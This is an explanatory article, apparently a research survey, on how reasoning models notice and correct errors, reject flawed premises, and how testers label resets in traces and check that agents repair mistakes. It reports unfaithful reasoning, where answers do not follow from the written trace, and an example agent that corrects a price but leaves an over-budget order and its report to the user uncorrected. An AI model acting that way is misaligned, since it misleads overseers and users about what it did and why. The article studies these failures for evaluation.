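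The repeat also showed that three runs may not predict a model's rejection score even a day later. With the same prompts, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 about a day later. It solved almost as many valid problems as before. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company had changed the model or whether Opus 5 varies more than three runs could show.

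### How far to trust the labels

Software counted the rejections by fixed rules, without a judge model. The sorting of misses into three kinds is less certain, because only AI models did it. GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 labelled 232 misses without knowing which model had written each reply, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements. The two labellers agreed on 94% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

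High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two models can misread a reply in the same way. The three labelling models were also among those tested, although hiding the names makes simple favouritism unlikely. Yang and Wang cut the categories from four to three after seeing where the labellers disagreed, and no human expert checked the results. They call this part of the study exploratory.

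The evidence for the 11 corrected answers is stronger, because the researchers confirmed that the numbers in each reply matched the solution to the corrected problem. The main doubt is how widely the result applies, because eight of the 12 misses come from one family of problems, the beams with a gauge, where one reading is easy to ignore. Nobody labelled the replies from the later runs, so we also don't know whether Opus 5 stated the flaw in the 18 problems it missed the second time.

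### Solving a tax case and checking it

In the engineering test, the models could explain themselves before choosing a status. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) allowed no explanation. They gave six models the text of US tax law and a description of a taxpayer, and asked only for the tax due as a single number, or a blank if the facts didn't determine it. There were 91 sound cases, 108 with a contradiction and 78 with a missing fact.

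One case describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who file their taxes separately. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that Alice owed $6,621. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the couple file jointly in the same year, without removing the original sentence. GPT-5 mini again answered $6,621. In a separate call, the researchers asked it only whether the facts were complete and consistent, and it reported a contradiction and identified the two statements.

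The table covers the four models that were accurate on the sound cases, with 89% to 97% of their answers within 10% of the correct tax. The last column gives the share of sound cases in which the model wrongly reported a contradiction.

| Model | Left a contradictory case blank | Gave the answer to the sound case | Reported the contradiction when asked to check | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
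| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% | 4.4% |

These four models did leave answers blank when a required number, such as Alice's income, was missing, in between 27% and 92% of cases. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing fact stops the calculation, while a contradiction supplies two values, so the model can pick one and continue. They did not see the reasoning traces. Some models may have noticed the conflict and chosen a value deliberately, as Fable 5.1 did with the gauge, but they could not explain that in a single-number answer.

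A second call that checks the facts can therefore catch many of the contradictions the first call misses. The researchers discarded the answer whenever the check reported a contradiction. All six models then left between 70% and 83% of the contradictory cases blank, and accuracy on sound cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how common contradictions are. If 10 of 1,000 cases contained one, the check would catch about eight of them at GPT-5 mini's rates and raise about 54 false alarms. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would catch eight and probably raise very few false alarms.

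The researchers also ran each case three times and looked for disagreement between the answers, but this worked less well, flagging only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Four of the six models ran at temperature zero, so a test with more randomness might do better. Pandey and colleagues used random samples and found that withholding an answer when the samples disagreed cut confident answers to false premises from 75% to 3%. Their questions may also suit the method better, because a model asked about something that doesn't exist may invent a different fact each time. In the Alice and Bob case, a model that always ignores the same sentence will answer $6,621 every time, so there is no disagreement to detect.

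The check was useful only for contradictions. It also labeled 80% of the sound cases as missing facts, often because the description left out details such as the taxpayer's age. A system that stopped whenever the check flagged a problem would have rejected most of the cases it could solve.

Some of the contradictions the models missed may not be contradictions. The four models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts over joint and separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of conflicts over the number of dependants. In a typical conflict over dependants, a taxpayer has a child but no dependants. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependant only if it meets certain tests of age and support. A model that does not flag this as a contradiction is right under the strict definition, so testers should check that every flawed question is impossible before counting misses. Yang and Wang's solvers do this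 for mechanics, but tax law has no equally simple check.

### Contradictions in a chain of logic

Puzzles in pure logic avoid most arguments about whether two facts conflict. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models puzzles with a chain of rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F). The puzzles state that A is true and C is false, then ask whether F is true. Since A is true, the rules imply that C is true, so the premises contradict each other. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the test counted only "Indeterminate" as correct.

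Seven of the models were *instruction-tuned*, which here means they answer directly without a long reasoning trace. Six of them never gave the correct answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. They usually followed the chain and answered "True". The nine reasoning models gave the correct answer between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. Most of the models could follow a chain of 128 steps almost perfectly when it contained no contradiction, so difficulty with the deduction doesn't explain these results. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) found a similar drop, from 100% to 0%, in three very small models. They then trained a model to check the facts first, which restored its score on the same kind of puzzle.

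The results for the reasoning models are imprecise because most come from only 40 puzzles. GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 84%. The effect of the contradiction's position varied by model. One small DeepSeek model scored 55% when the contradiction came first and 90% when it came last, while two larger models did better when it came first. Each score in that comparison is based on only 20 puzzles.

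The scoring rule is also open to dispute. The prompt gave no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when the premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, while the reasoning models had thousands, so the gap between the two groups may come partly from having enough tokens to work through the chain.

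The benchmark has no exact twins either. Its puzzles without a contradiction use chains of different lengths, and their correct answer is always "True". A twin of the puzzle above would include the premise that C is true instead of false. The tester should also include puzzles whose premises are consistent but don't settle the question, so that a model can't do well by answering "Indeterminate" to anything unusual.

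### Rejecting the user's claim is not retracting one's own

In all these tests the contradiction came from the user. When GPT-6 Astra rejected the beam problem, it withdrew nothing, because it had never claimed that the gauge was right. A high rejection rate shows that a model can refuse a bad question, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model will give up a bad answer of its own. A model that does the first may not do the second, since Tsui found that models correct an error in the user's message far more often than the same error in their own turn.

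The engineering study also suggests that a model can be much better at one of these abilities than another. Yang and Wang asked the models to find a planted error in 21 worked solutions to the simpler problems, and Opus 4.8 found the wrong step in all 21. But it rejected only 6 of the 20 flawed questions in the same set when given no warning, and 17 when told to check. They also planned to test whether models correct their own solutions, but did not run that part.

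A flawed question can still lead to a retraction. Suppose a model works through the pens question and writes "The shop takes £126," then writes "That can't stand, because 63 pens don't match the 53 in the question." The model has withdrawn its own provisional answer of £126. The final status would be the same if it had rejected the question in its first line, so only the reasoning trace can show the difference.

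## Finding and labelling resets in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words, so a reader can easily miss a contradiction between lines that are far apart. Two people who read the same trace may also disagree about whether the model retracted an earlier claim. Testers therefore need a written procedure for labelling resets and a measure of how often labellers agree when they use it.

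### A procedure for labelling

1. Split the trace into numbered steps with one inference each, and give every labeller the same numbering.
2. Mark each pair of steps whose claims cannot both be true. Leave out anything that the model only supposed or offered as an alternative.
3. Look for a statement that the earlier claim was wrong. If there is one, label the claim *retracted*.
4. If there is none, see which claim the model relies on from then on. If it relies only on the later one, label the earlier claim *silently replaced*. Otherwise, label the conflict *unresolved*.
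5. Only then open the answer key. A silent replacement counts as a silent correction if the new value is right, and a retraction counts as false if the old value was right.

The answer key comes last because a labeller who knows that the answer is wrong may search harder for contradictions. Here is a short trace for the pens problem, split into steps:

| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 1 | "12 boxes of 5 pens make 50." |
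| 2 | "With the loose pens, that makes 53." |
| 3 | "Check: 6 boxes hold 30, so 12 hold 60." |
| 4 | "60 + 3 = 63." |

Step 3 conflicts with step 1, and step 4 conflicts with step 2. The trace contains no statement that anything was wrong, but the model uses 60 from step 3 onwards and reaches the right total, so this is a silent correction. Both conflicts come from one slip, so the tester should count them as one error. Otherwise a model would seem to make more errors the longer it builds on a single mistake.

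### The AbductionBench rubric

In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues automated a similar procedure. One judge model cuts the trace into steps, and another labels every step. The software rejects any reply that doesn't contain exactly one label per step, which catches a judge that skips or merges steps.

The judge labels a mistaken claim *backtracking* if the model explicitly recognises the error and changes direction, and an *unresolved contradiction* if it doesn't. The rubric has no label for silent correction, so the trace above gets two unresolved contradictions, in steps 1 and 2. A tester who adopts the rubric should split the *unresolved contradiction* label according to which claim the model relies on in the end.

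The judge marks an unresolved contradiction at the earlier claim, and backtracking at the later step where the model corrects itself. Salimi and colleagues found that unresolved contradictions were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, and call them the earliest sign in the trace of an eventual error. But a judge can label step 1 only after reading the later step that contradicts it, so nobody could use the label as a warning while the model was still writing. The labelling rule also pushes the average positions of the two labels apart whatever the models do, because the last step can never be an unresolved contradiction and the first can never be backtracking.

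The judge receives only the steps, not the question or the correct answer, so the outcome can't influence its labels. But it also can't distinguish a false retraction from a valid one or find conflicts between the trace and the question.

Two of the paper's examples show why people need to check such labels. In the detective story that describes Homer as both a janitor and a financial advisor, Gemini-3.8-Flash ends its trace by re-examining whether Homer had the opportunity to commit the murder. The judge called this backtracking, although the model hadn't said that any earlier claim was wrong. The heading "Reconsidering Opportunity" may have misled the judge. In another story, GPT-5.6-Luna accuses the wrong person, Rusty, in its first sentence and bases its whole case on that accusation. The paper presents this as an unresolved contradiction, but the trace is consistent, though wrong, because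 no later sentence conflicts with the accusation. Salimi and colleagues reviewed random samples of the judge's output and revised their prompts, but acknowledge that they did not evaluate its quality systematically.

### Doubtful cases

The largest study of resets so far uses a different rule. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for *shifts* in more than a million traces. A shift needs both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material revision of the earlier idea. GPT-4o judged the traces, and six volunteers labelled a small sample for comparison. The volunteers' instructions were stricter than the judge's main prompt. Volunteers had to look for a real change of method and ignore minor arithmetic fixes, while the judge could also accept a corrected hypothesis or a resolved contradiction.

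The table applies the three sets of instructions to some doubtful cases.

| Case | Salimi and colleagues | Judge of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Their volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 5 = 50. Wait, that's wrong. It's 60." | Backtracking | Probably a shift | No shift |
| The model says "wait" and swaps an awkward method for an easier one, without having made an error | No backtracking | Shift | Shift |
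| The model uses 60 after writing 50, without comment | Unresolved contradiction | No shift | No shift |
| "12 × 5 = 60. Wait, let me check. Yes, 60." | Neither label | No shift | No shift |

The volunteers' instructions exclude the first row, even though it is the plainest kind of retraction. The second row contains no error to retract, but both sets of instructions in the shift study count it as a shift. A high rate of shifts is therefore weak evidence that a model often withdraws false claims.

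Under the narrower rule in *CEDAR-GRPO*, the first row depends on whether "50" counts as a hypothesis that the model changed. The paper treats more backtracking as a sign of stronger reasoning. Its training method raised accuracy, and the traces of the one model it analysed also contained more backtracking afterwards. Salimi is the first author of both this paper and AbductionBench, where mid-trace backtracking was more common when the answer was wrong. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and rules differ, but they show that a tester can't assume more backtracking is better. *CEDAR-GRPO* used measures chosen to be harder for a model to inflate by writing more or by hedging, and did not reward backtracking directly.

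One item from the volunteers' test shows how hard these decisions can be. It asks how many values a can take if a and b have a greatest common divisor of 210 and a least common multiple of 210³, and a is smaller than b. The model concludes that a and b are both 210, notices that this doesn't fit, tries other combinations, and answers that there are infinitely many values. The right answer is 8. GPT-4o labelled this a shift, but the model never says which claim was wrong, and it never corrects its mistake of listing the prime factors of 210 as 2, 3 and 5, without 7. A tester who took the label as evidence of self-correction would credit the model for changing its approach without fixing that error.

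### Why counting "wait" and "actually" is not enough

Counting words such as "wait" and "actually" doesn't reliably identify resets, although it is easy to automate and gives the same result every time. In the last row of the table above, "wait" introduces a check that confirms the answer. "Actually" can introduce a fact without correcting anything. Nearly all the failures that Yang and colleagues read contained checks that stayed within the irrelevant line of thought.

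Word counts also miss every silent correction and any retraction phrased in unexpected words. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a list of cue words only as a first filter. Their list covers pauses, admissions of error, failed checks and phrases such as "dead end". If a trace contained none of these, the software recorded no shift and did not send the trace to the judge. To test the filter, people read 100 maths traces that contained no cue words and found no shifts.

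A sample of 100 is too small to show that the filter misses few shifts. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the full procedure detected shifts in only 2.65% of the same model's maths traces. The filter could therefore have missed as many shifts as it found.

Cue words are still useful for finding passages to read. A tester could have a judge examine every trace that contains one, plus a random sample of the rest.

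### Measuring agreement

Most traces contain no reset, so two labellers can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about most of the resets. Suppose two labellers read 100 traces and each finds five resets, but only three are the same. They agree on those three and on the 93 traces that neither marked, which is 96%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

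Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned the same number of each label at random. In this example, p_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, which is a much better measure of how far the two labellers differ about resets than the observed agreement of 0.96.

The same thing happened in practice when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave GPT-4o five versions of the judge's prompt. The resulting labels agreed on more than 98% of the traces, but kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.77 across four stages of the tested model's training. This shows how much the prompt's wording affects the labels, but not whether the labels are right.

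A comparison with people tests that more directly. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the volunteers on 18 of 20 traces (kappa 0.79), which the paper calls comparable to agreement between experts. But with only 20 traces, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The volunteers also agreed with one another only 70% of the time on average (kappa 0.42), so their majority verdict may depend on who took part. A high score against that majority won't mean very much until the rule is clearer.

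A better check would sample separately from the traces the judge marked and the traces it didn't. Suppose a judge finds resets in 200 of 10,000 traces. People read 100 of the 200 and confirm 90, then read 100 of the other 9,800 and find two resets. At those rates, the judge found about 180 real resets and missed about 196. The second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two traces, but it is reason to read more unmarked ones. A simple random sample of 100 traces would have contained only about four resets, too few to estimate how often the judge marks resets wrongly or misses them.

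d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also took some precautions that other testers could copy. The judge had to quote the text just before and after the first cue, so that a person could check its verdict quickly. They shuffled the traces and hid the model's name and the correctness of its answer from the volunteers. They recorded "no shift" whenever the judge was unsure or its reply was unreadable, which avoids some false positives but makes the reported rate too low if the judge is often unsure. They also cut each trace off at 4,096 characters. Their models wrote short traces, so this probably lost little, but it would hide most of the resets in a long one.

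### Checking with a solver or a changed number

A logic solver is a program that determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true. It can check for contradictions without relying on a judge's overall impression. The tester translates each claim into a formula and runs the solver on the whole set. In the pens example, "12 boxes", "5 pens in each box" and "50 boxed pens" can't all be true. A solver can also find conflicts that comparing claims in pairs would miss. For example, a trace might claim that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Carol and Carol is older than Ann. These claims can't all be true, although any two of them can.

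The solver's result is reliable only if the translation is accurate. If a language model writes the formulas, it may drop a condition or accidentally resolve the contradiction. The tester also has to remove claims that the model has retracted and keep suppositions separate from assertions, or the solver will report a contradiction in every successful retraction and every proof by contradiction. Solvers suit arithmetic and formal puzzles, but are much harder to use on a murder mystery in which the model calls someone "a likely suspect".

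Changing a number in the trace helps show whether the model used what it wrote. Suppose a trace says "12 × 5 = 50" and ends with 63. The tester changes the 50 to 45, cuts the trace off there, and lets the model continue several times. If it still answers 63 every time, the wrong product probably didn't determine the answer. If it often answers 48, the model relies on the written product, and the original correction is more likely to have been a response to it. Like tests with planted errors, this requires prefilling.

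The tester can also change the question to put 6 pens in each box instead of 5, which makes the right answer 75. A model that recovers from its slips by calculating should get this right, while one that had memorised the original problem might still answer 63.

### What silent correction means for trust in a trace

Silent corrections differ in how much of the answer the trace explains. In the four-step trace above, the model writes out the calculation that leads to 63, although the trace doesn't explain what happened to the 50. But a model could also write "12 × 5 = 50, and 50 + 3 = 63". The answer is right, but nothing in the trace supports it, so the model must have got 63 in some way that it did not write down.

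The second case is worse for anyone who uses traces to supervise a model. If the written steps didn't produce this answer, they may not have produced the others either, even where the steps look sound. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Yee and colleagues studied how models recover from errors in the reasoning text, and separated the recoveries that the text accounted for from those that it didn't. Models recovered more often when an error was obvious or when the context contained more evidence for the right answer, but these factors affected the two kinds of recovery differently. Yee and colleagues took this as a sign that different mechanisms produce them. The distinction still holds, though the study predates today's reasoning models and its rates are out of date.

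In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues searched ordinary traces for silent corrections. They could attribute nearly all they found to *contamination*, meaning that the test problems had probably been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized an answer can give it regardless of what its trace contains. This suggests that silent corrections on familiar benchmarks may overstate how often models silently correct themselves on new problems. Contamination doesn't make traces on familiar problems more trustworthy, because the answer still came from outside the trace.

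A tester should therefore report the two kinds of silent correction separately and use new or altered problems where possible. If a trace gives a correct answer without valid steps leading to it, the tester should be less confident that the model's traces record its reasoning.

### Whether spontaneous resets go with better answers

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set out to test the idea that reasoning models have "Aha!" moments, in which they suddenly see their mistake and solve the problem. They trained small open models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers, and tested them at regular points during training. At each point, the main model wrote eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures. The problems were cryptic crossword clues, competition mathematics from the MATH-500 set, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a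 crowded grid to free a car.

They found shifts in about 6.3% of all traces. The table gives the results for each model and kind of problem.

| Model | Problems | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
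| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, the paper's main comparison is 2.57% accuracy in traces with a shift against 16.44% in traces without one. Most of that gap comes from mixing the three kinds of problem. About 83% of this model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved, so the traces with shifts would have scored only about 5% even if shifts had made no difference within any of the three kinds.

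Mathematics gives a fairer comparison, and there the gap is 18.35 percentage points. Hard problems may cause both more errors and more shifts, which could explain part of the gap. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for which problem each trace was attempting, the gap shrank to about 8.3 points but remained statistically significant. Problem difficulty therefore explains more than half, but not all, of the gap.

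The adjustment can't account for a bad start. A model may begin the same problem well in one run and badly in another, then reset only in the bad run. Traces with resets would then score lower even if every reset improved the model's chances. The study therefore shows that shifts are associated with lower accuracy in these models, but not that they cause it, although the paper calls them "generally harmful".

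The crossword result is unclear. In the table, traces with shifts did better, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the clue. In another analysis in the paper, based on the same number of traces, those with shifts did 6.24 points worse.

The prompts may also have affected the results. The crossword prompt included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever an attempt failed a check, so some of the shifts were not spontaneous and followed failures by design. The maths prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, which leaves a model that abandons its first approach halfway with less room to finish the second. Today's reasoning models often write many times that length.

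All the trained models have at most 8 billion parameters. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and report that both were less accurate when their reasoning shifted. But they give R1's shift rate as 4.96% in one place and as no more than 0.25% at any temperature in another. The R1 result adds little evidence until someone reconciles those figures.

The paper also defines a stricter "Aha!" moment, which requires that the model failed the problem at every earlier point in training, seldom shifted on it before, and now does better in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Such events were very rare, but the test was unlikely to find many. With eight traces per problem and a shift rate of 2.6%, most problems have no trace with a shift at any given point in training, and in those cases the software records no "Aha!" moment.

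### Reconsideration prompted from outside

The same study found a clear gain on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for reconsideration. The researchers ran each problem a second time and appended "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gains were only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

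On the maths problems, the second pass corrected 50,574 answers, about 23% of those that were wrong at first, and made 23,500 answers wrong, about 23% of those that were right at first. The score rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The gain is real, since repeating the same prompt should on average change as many answers in one direction as in the other. But the figures don't show that the model could distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. A majority vote over several attempts might have raised the score as much.

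The gain was larger on problems where the model was more uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by averaging *entropy* over the response. Entropy, −Σ p log p for token probabilities p, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. A product could use such a measure to decide when a second pass is worth running.

Spontaneous shifts weren't reliably helpful even when uncertainty was high. In the most uncertain fifth of the maths traces, those with a shift scored 7.4 points lower than those without, compared with 22.9 points lower in the other four-fifths. After adjusting for the problem, the difference in the uncertain group was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that shifts occur in attempts that are already going badly. When most attempts are going badly, we can infer less about any one of them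 from a shift.

### Evidence that some resets go with success

A study from February 2026 found the opposite association in models that reason in *hidden states*, the internal numbers a model computes before it produces any text. It reported reversals in 32% of cases, and accuracy was higher in those cases. These reversals leave no text to label, so neither a cue list nor a judge model would find them, and the 32% can't be compared directly with the 6.3% for written shifts. But the result is evidence against a general claim that a change of direction indicates failure, and it suggests that some useful corrections never appear in the trace.

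Timing may explain some of the disagreement about written resets. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi linked early, isolated repairs to correct solutions and late clusters of reversals to wrong ones, so averaging over both kinds could show no effect or a harmful one. Data from Salimi and colleagues fit this pattern only partly, because backtracking peaked near the middle of the trace and was more common in wrong answers around that point. They pooled eight models that backtracked at very different rates, including GPT-5.6-Luna, which did so in only 1 of 684 traces.

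Testers should record the total number of resets, the position of each one and its distance from the previous one. Suppose two traces each contain three resets in 40 steps. In the first, they occur at steps 4, 15 and 27, and the model finishes each new line of reasoning before it finds another error. In the second, they occur at steps 34, 36 and 38, as the model alternates between two answers. The user has much less reason to trust whichever answer the second trace happens to end on.

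Late clusters of resets could still be a symptom of a difficult problem rather than a cause of failure, since a model that is stuck will keep changing direction. A product could use a late cluster as a reason to warn the user or start a fresh attempt, but preventing the resets might not improve the answers.

### The comparison that would settle it

To test whether resets help, an evaluator has to compare continuations with and without a reset from the same point in the same trace, so that both start from the same problem and the same flawed reasoning.

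The tester finds a reset, cuts the trace just before it, and asks the model to answer immediately, which gives the provisional answer. The tester then lets the model continue from the same cut many times under two conditions, with the same length limit in both. In one, the model may reset freely. In the other, the software prevents resets, for example by rejecting any continuation in which a judge finds one and sampling another.

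Suppose a tester does this at 100 resets. The provisional answers are right in 20 cases. Continuations are right in 28 cases without the reset and in 40 with it. The resets therefore raised accuracy by 12 points over continuing without one, and further reasoning alone accounts for the other 8 points of improvement over the provisional answers. If traces that never contained a reset are right 80% of the time, comparing that figure with the 40% would wrongly suggest that resets greatly reduce accuracy.

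Discarding continuations with resets may leave an unrepresentative sample. If the model resets whenever it notices an error, the remaining continuations are those in which it noticed no error. Blocking words such as "wait" while the model writes avoids this problem, but it may make the text unnatural, and the model can still correct itself using other words. A tester can use both methods and compare the results. The tester should also cut some traces at random points where no reset followed, to check that the procedure itself doesn't change accuracy.

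Without prefilling, a tester can still label the last answer the model stated before each reset and compare it with the final answer. This shows how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, as the first of the four tests for counting a reset requires. The comparison can't separate the effect of the reset from that of the extra reasoning, and it leaves out traces in which the model reset before stating any answer.

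## Checking that a recognised error is repaired

A model that writes "that can't be right" has noticed an error, but it still has to *locate* the step where the error arose and repair it. In the pens example, a model could recognise that 53 is too low but then replace the correct number of loose pens with a wrong one instead of fixing the multiplication.

A repair can also happen without any sign that the model noticed the error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded the start, recognition and repair of each error separately in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. In one run, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field of a flight search at step 3, recognised the mistake at step 5, and reopened the airline's site at step 8. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, and 172 of those recoveries showed no sign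 of recognition. The researchers counted a targeted correction as recognition even if the agent said nothing about it, so in some of these 172 cases the agent may have moved past the error simply by continuing with the task.

### Locating the error

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from repairing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. They then asked five models to identify that step or say that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.87% of the time. On four of the five tasks, people without special training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were, so ambiguous mistakes don't explain the low scores.

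To test repair, their software cut each solution off just before the first wrong step, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let it finish from there. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Wrong answers corrected: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
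| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped. Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct their errors once they know where the errors are, but this overstates the result, because 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. PaLM 2 also didn't have to recognise the error, since the software removed the faulty step. The model then wrote every later step from scratch, so none of those steps could keep a value from the deleted one. The study therefore can't show whether a model that retracts a claim goes on to correct the conclusions it had already drawn from that claim.

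Language models had trouble locating errors for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. Some recent models do much better, at least on simpler problems, as Opus 4.8 did with Yang and Wang's worked solutions.

### Following a withdrawn claim to its consequences

To check a repair, the tester can work through the trace and the log of the agent's actions:

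1. Write down exactly what the model withdrew.
2. List every later claim, decision and action that depended on it.
3. Cross out any item that has enough support without the withdrawn claim.
4. Take the remaining items in order and see whether the model redid or withdrew each one, and whether the new version is right.
5. Check that the model left unrelated items alone.

The first step fails if the retraction is vague. Prasad and colleagues had a judge model reject any retraction that didn't state which part of a claim it withdrew. For example, "The above claim is wrong" doesn't pass if the claim contained a name, a date and a percentage.

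The third and fourth steps follow rules that *Weaver* (2026) sets out for a system that answers questions from stored memories of a user. When a premise changes, the system reassesses the conclusions that depend on it, in order of dependence. It can keep a conclusion if separate evidence supports it. Evidence against a conclusion doesn't establish the opposite, so a replacement needs its own support.

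Suppose a user asks an agent to order 12 boxes of pens if they cost no more than £40 in total. The agent reads the price as £3 a box, places the order and tells the user that it cost £36. It then rereads the page and writes that the price of £3 was wrong and that a box costs £4, but does nothing more.

| Item | Depends on the price? | What a full repair needs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
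| Price of £3 a box | Withdrawn claim | £4 | Corrected it |
| Total of £36 | Yes | £48 | Left it |
| Decision that the order is within budget | Yes | Reverse it | Left it |
| Order for 12 boxes | Yes | Cancel it, cut it to 10 boxes or ask the user | Left it |
| Message to the user | Yes | Send a correction | Left it |
| Count of 60 pens | No | Nothing | Left it |

After the retraction, the agent redid none of the four items that depended on the price, and the user has an order that is £8 over budget. A tester who looked only at the retraction would record a successful repair. Searching the log for "36" would find the total and the message but could miss the budget decision and the order, which needn't contain that number, so someone has to read the log and work out what each action relied on.

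The last row of the table matters too, because a model that recalculates everything after a retraction may introduce an error into a part that was correct. *DeltaLogic* (2026) describes a test that could catch this. The test changes one premise of a logic problem in a way whose correct effect on the conclusion is known in advance. It then distinguishes models that keep an outdated conclusion from models that revise one unnecessarily and models that decline to answer. Small models that seemed competent on the original problems failed after minimal changes, and models of similar size failed in different ways.

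### When a tool returns a wrong value

An agent may also have to recover from an error made by one of its tools. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RITE* with software for online retail. In one example, a user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, a tool that should report the user's interest as "local sports" reports "blockchain" instead. The reply has the right format and no error message, so the agent can only tell from context that it is wrong. *RITE* calls this a *silent error*.

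They chose 167 points in recorded runs of nine real workflows and made three versions of each, in which the agent received either the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an obvious failure such as an error message. Ten models then continued from the same history for up to 25 steps. The table shows the range across the models.

| What the agent received | Runs in which it noticed | Tasks completed |
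|---|---|---|
| Correct value | – | 71.6–82.7% |
| Obvious failure | 46.8–59.4% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Plausible wrong value | 20.8–33.6% | 27.7–40.3% |

Here "noticed" means that the agent identified a problem and acted on it, for example by consulting another tool. An agent that remarked on an odd value and carried on regardless doesn't count, so this definition understates the gap between recognising a problem and repairing it.

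Even when the agent noticed a silent error, its latest result from the affected tool was still wrong in 57.8% of those runs. Agents that noticed the error completed 65.5% of their tasks when they called that tool again and 38.7% when they didn't.

Calling the tool again didn't guarantee success either. Zhang and colleagues read runs that failed although the agent had obtained usable evidence, and describe three ways in which it went to waste:

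- **Reasoning overwrite:** the agent uses the recovered value at first, then replaces it with a rule of its own.
- **Lossy selection:** the agent alters the recovered options while choosing between them. One agent had to select a single topic but merged two.
- **Unsupported synthesis:** the agent uses the corrected value but adds claims that the evidence doesn't contain, such as how long someone watched a video.

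In an example of reasoning overwrite, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last comment in the opening stage of a live stream after the researchers had shifted the start and end times by 140 seconds. The model called the tool again, obtained the correct times and fetched the right comments. When another tool returned no information about the stages, the model assumed the opening lasted ten minutes and chose a much earlier comment. The guess was somewhat plausible, since the interval it had recovered lasted an hour, but the model had replaced a value it had checked with one it had made up. The paper doesn't report how common each of the three patterns was.

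### Why the two success rates don't prove that fetching helped

The agents decided whether to call the tool again, so the runs in which they did may already have been easier. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, whether or not they make a second call. If three quarters of the runs with a second call involve easy tasks, but only a third of the runs without one do, the success rates will be 65% with a second call and 40% without. Those rates are close to the real ones, even though the second call has no effect in this example. The tasks in RITE did vary a lot in difficulty, with success after a silent error ranging from 14.0% to 50.7% depending on the kind of error.

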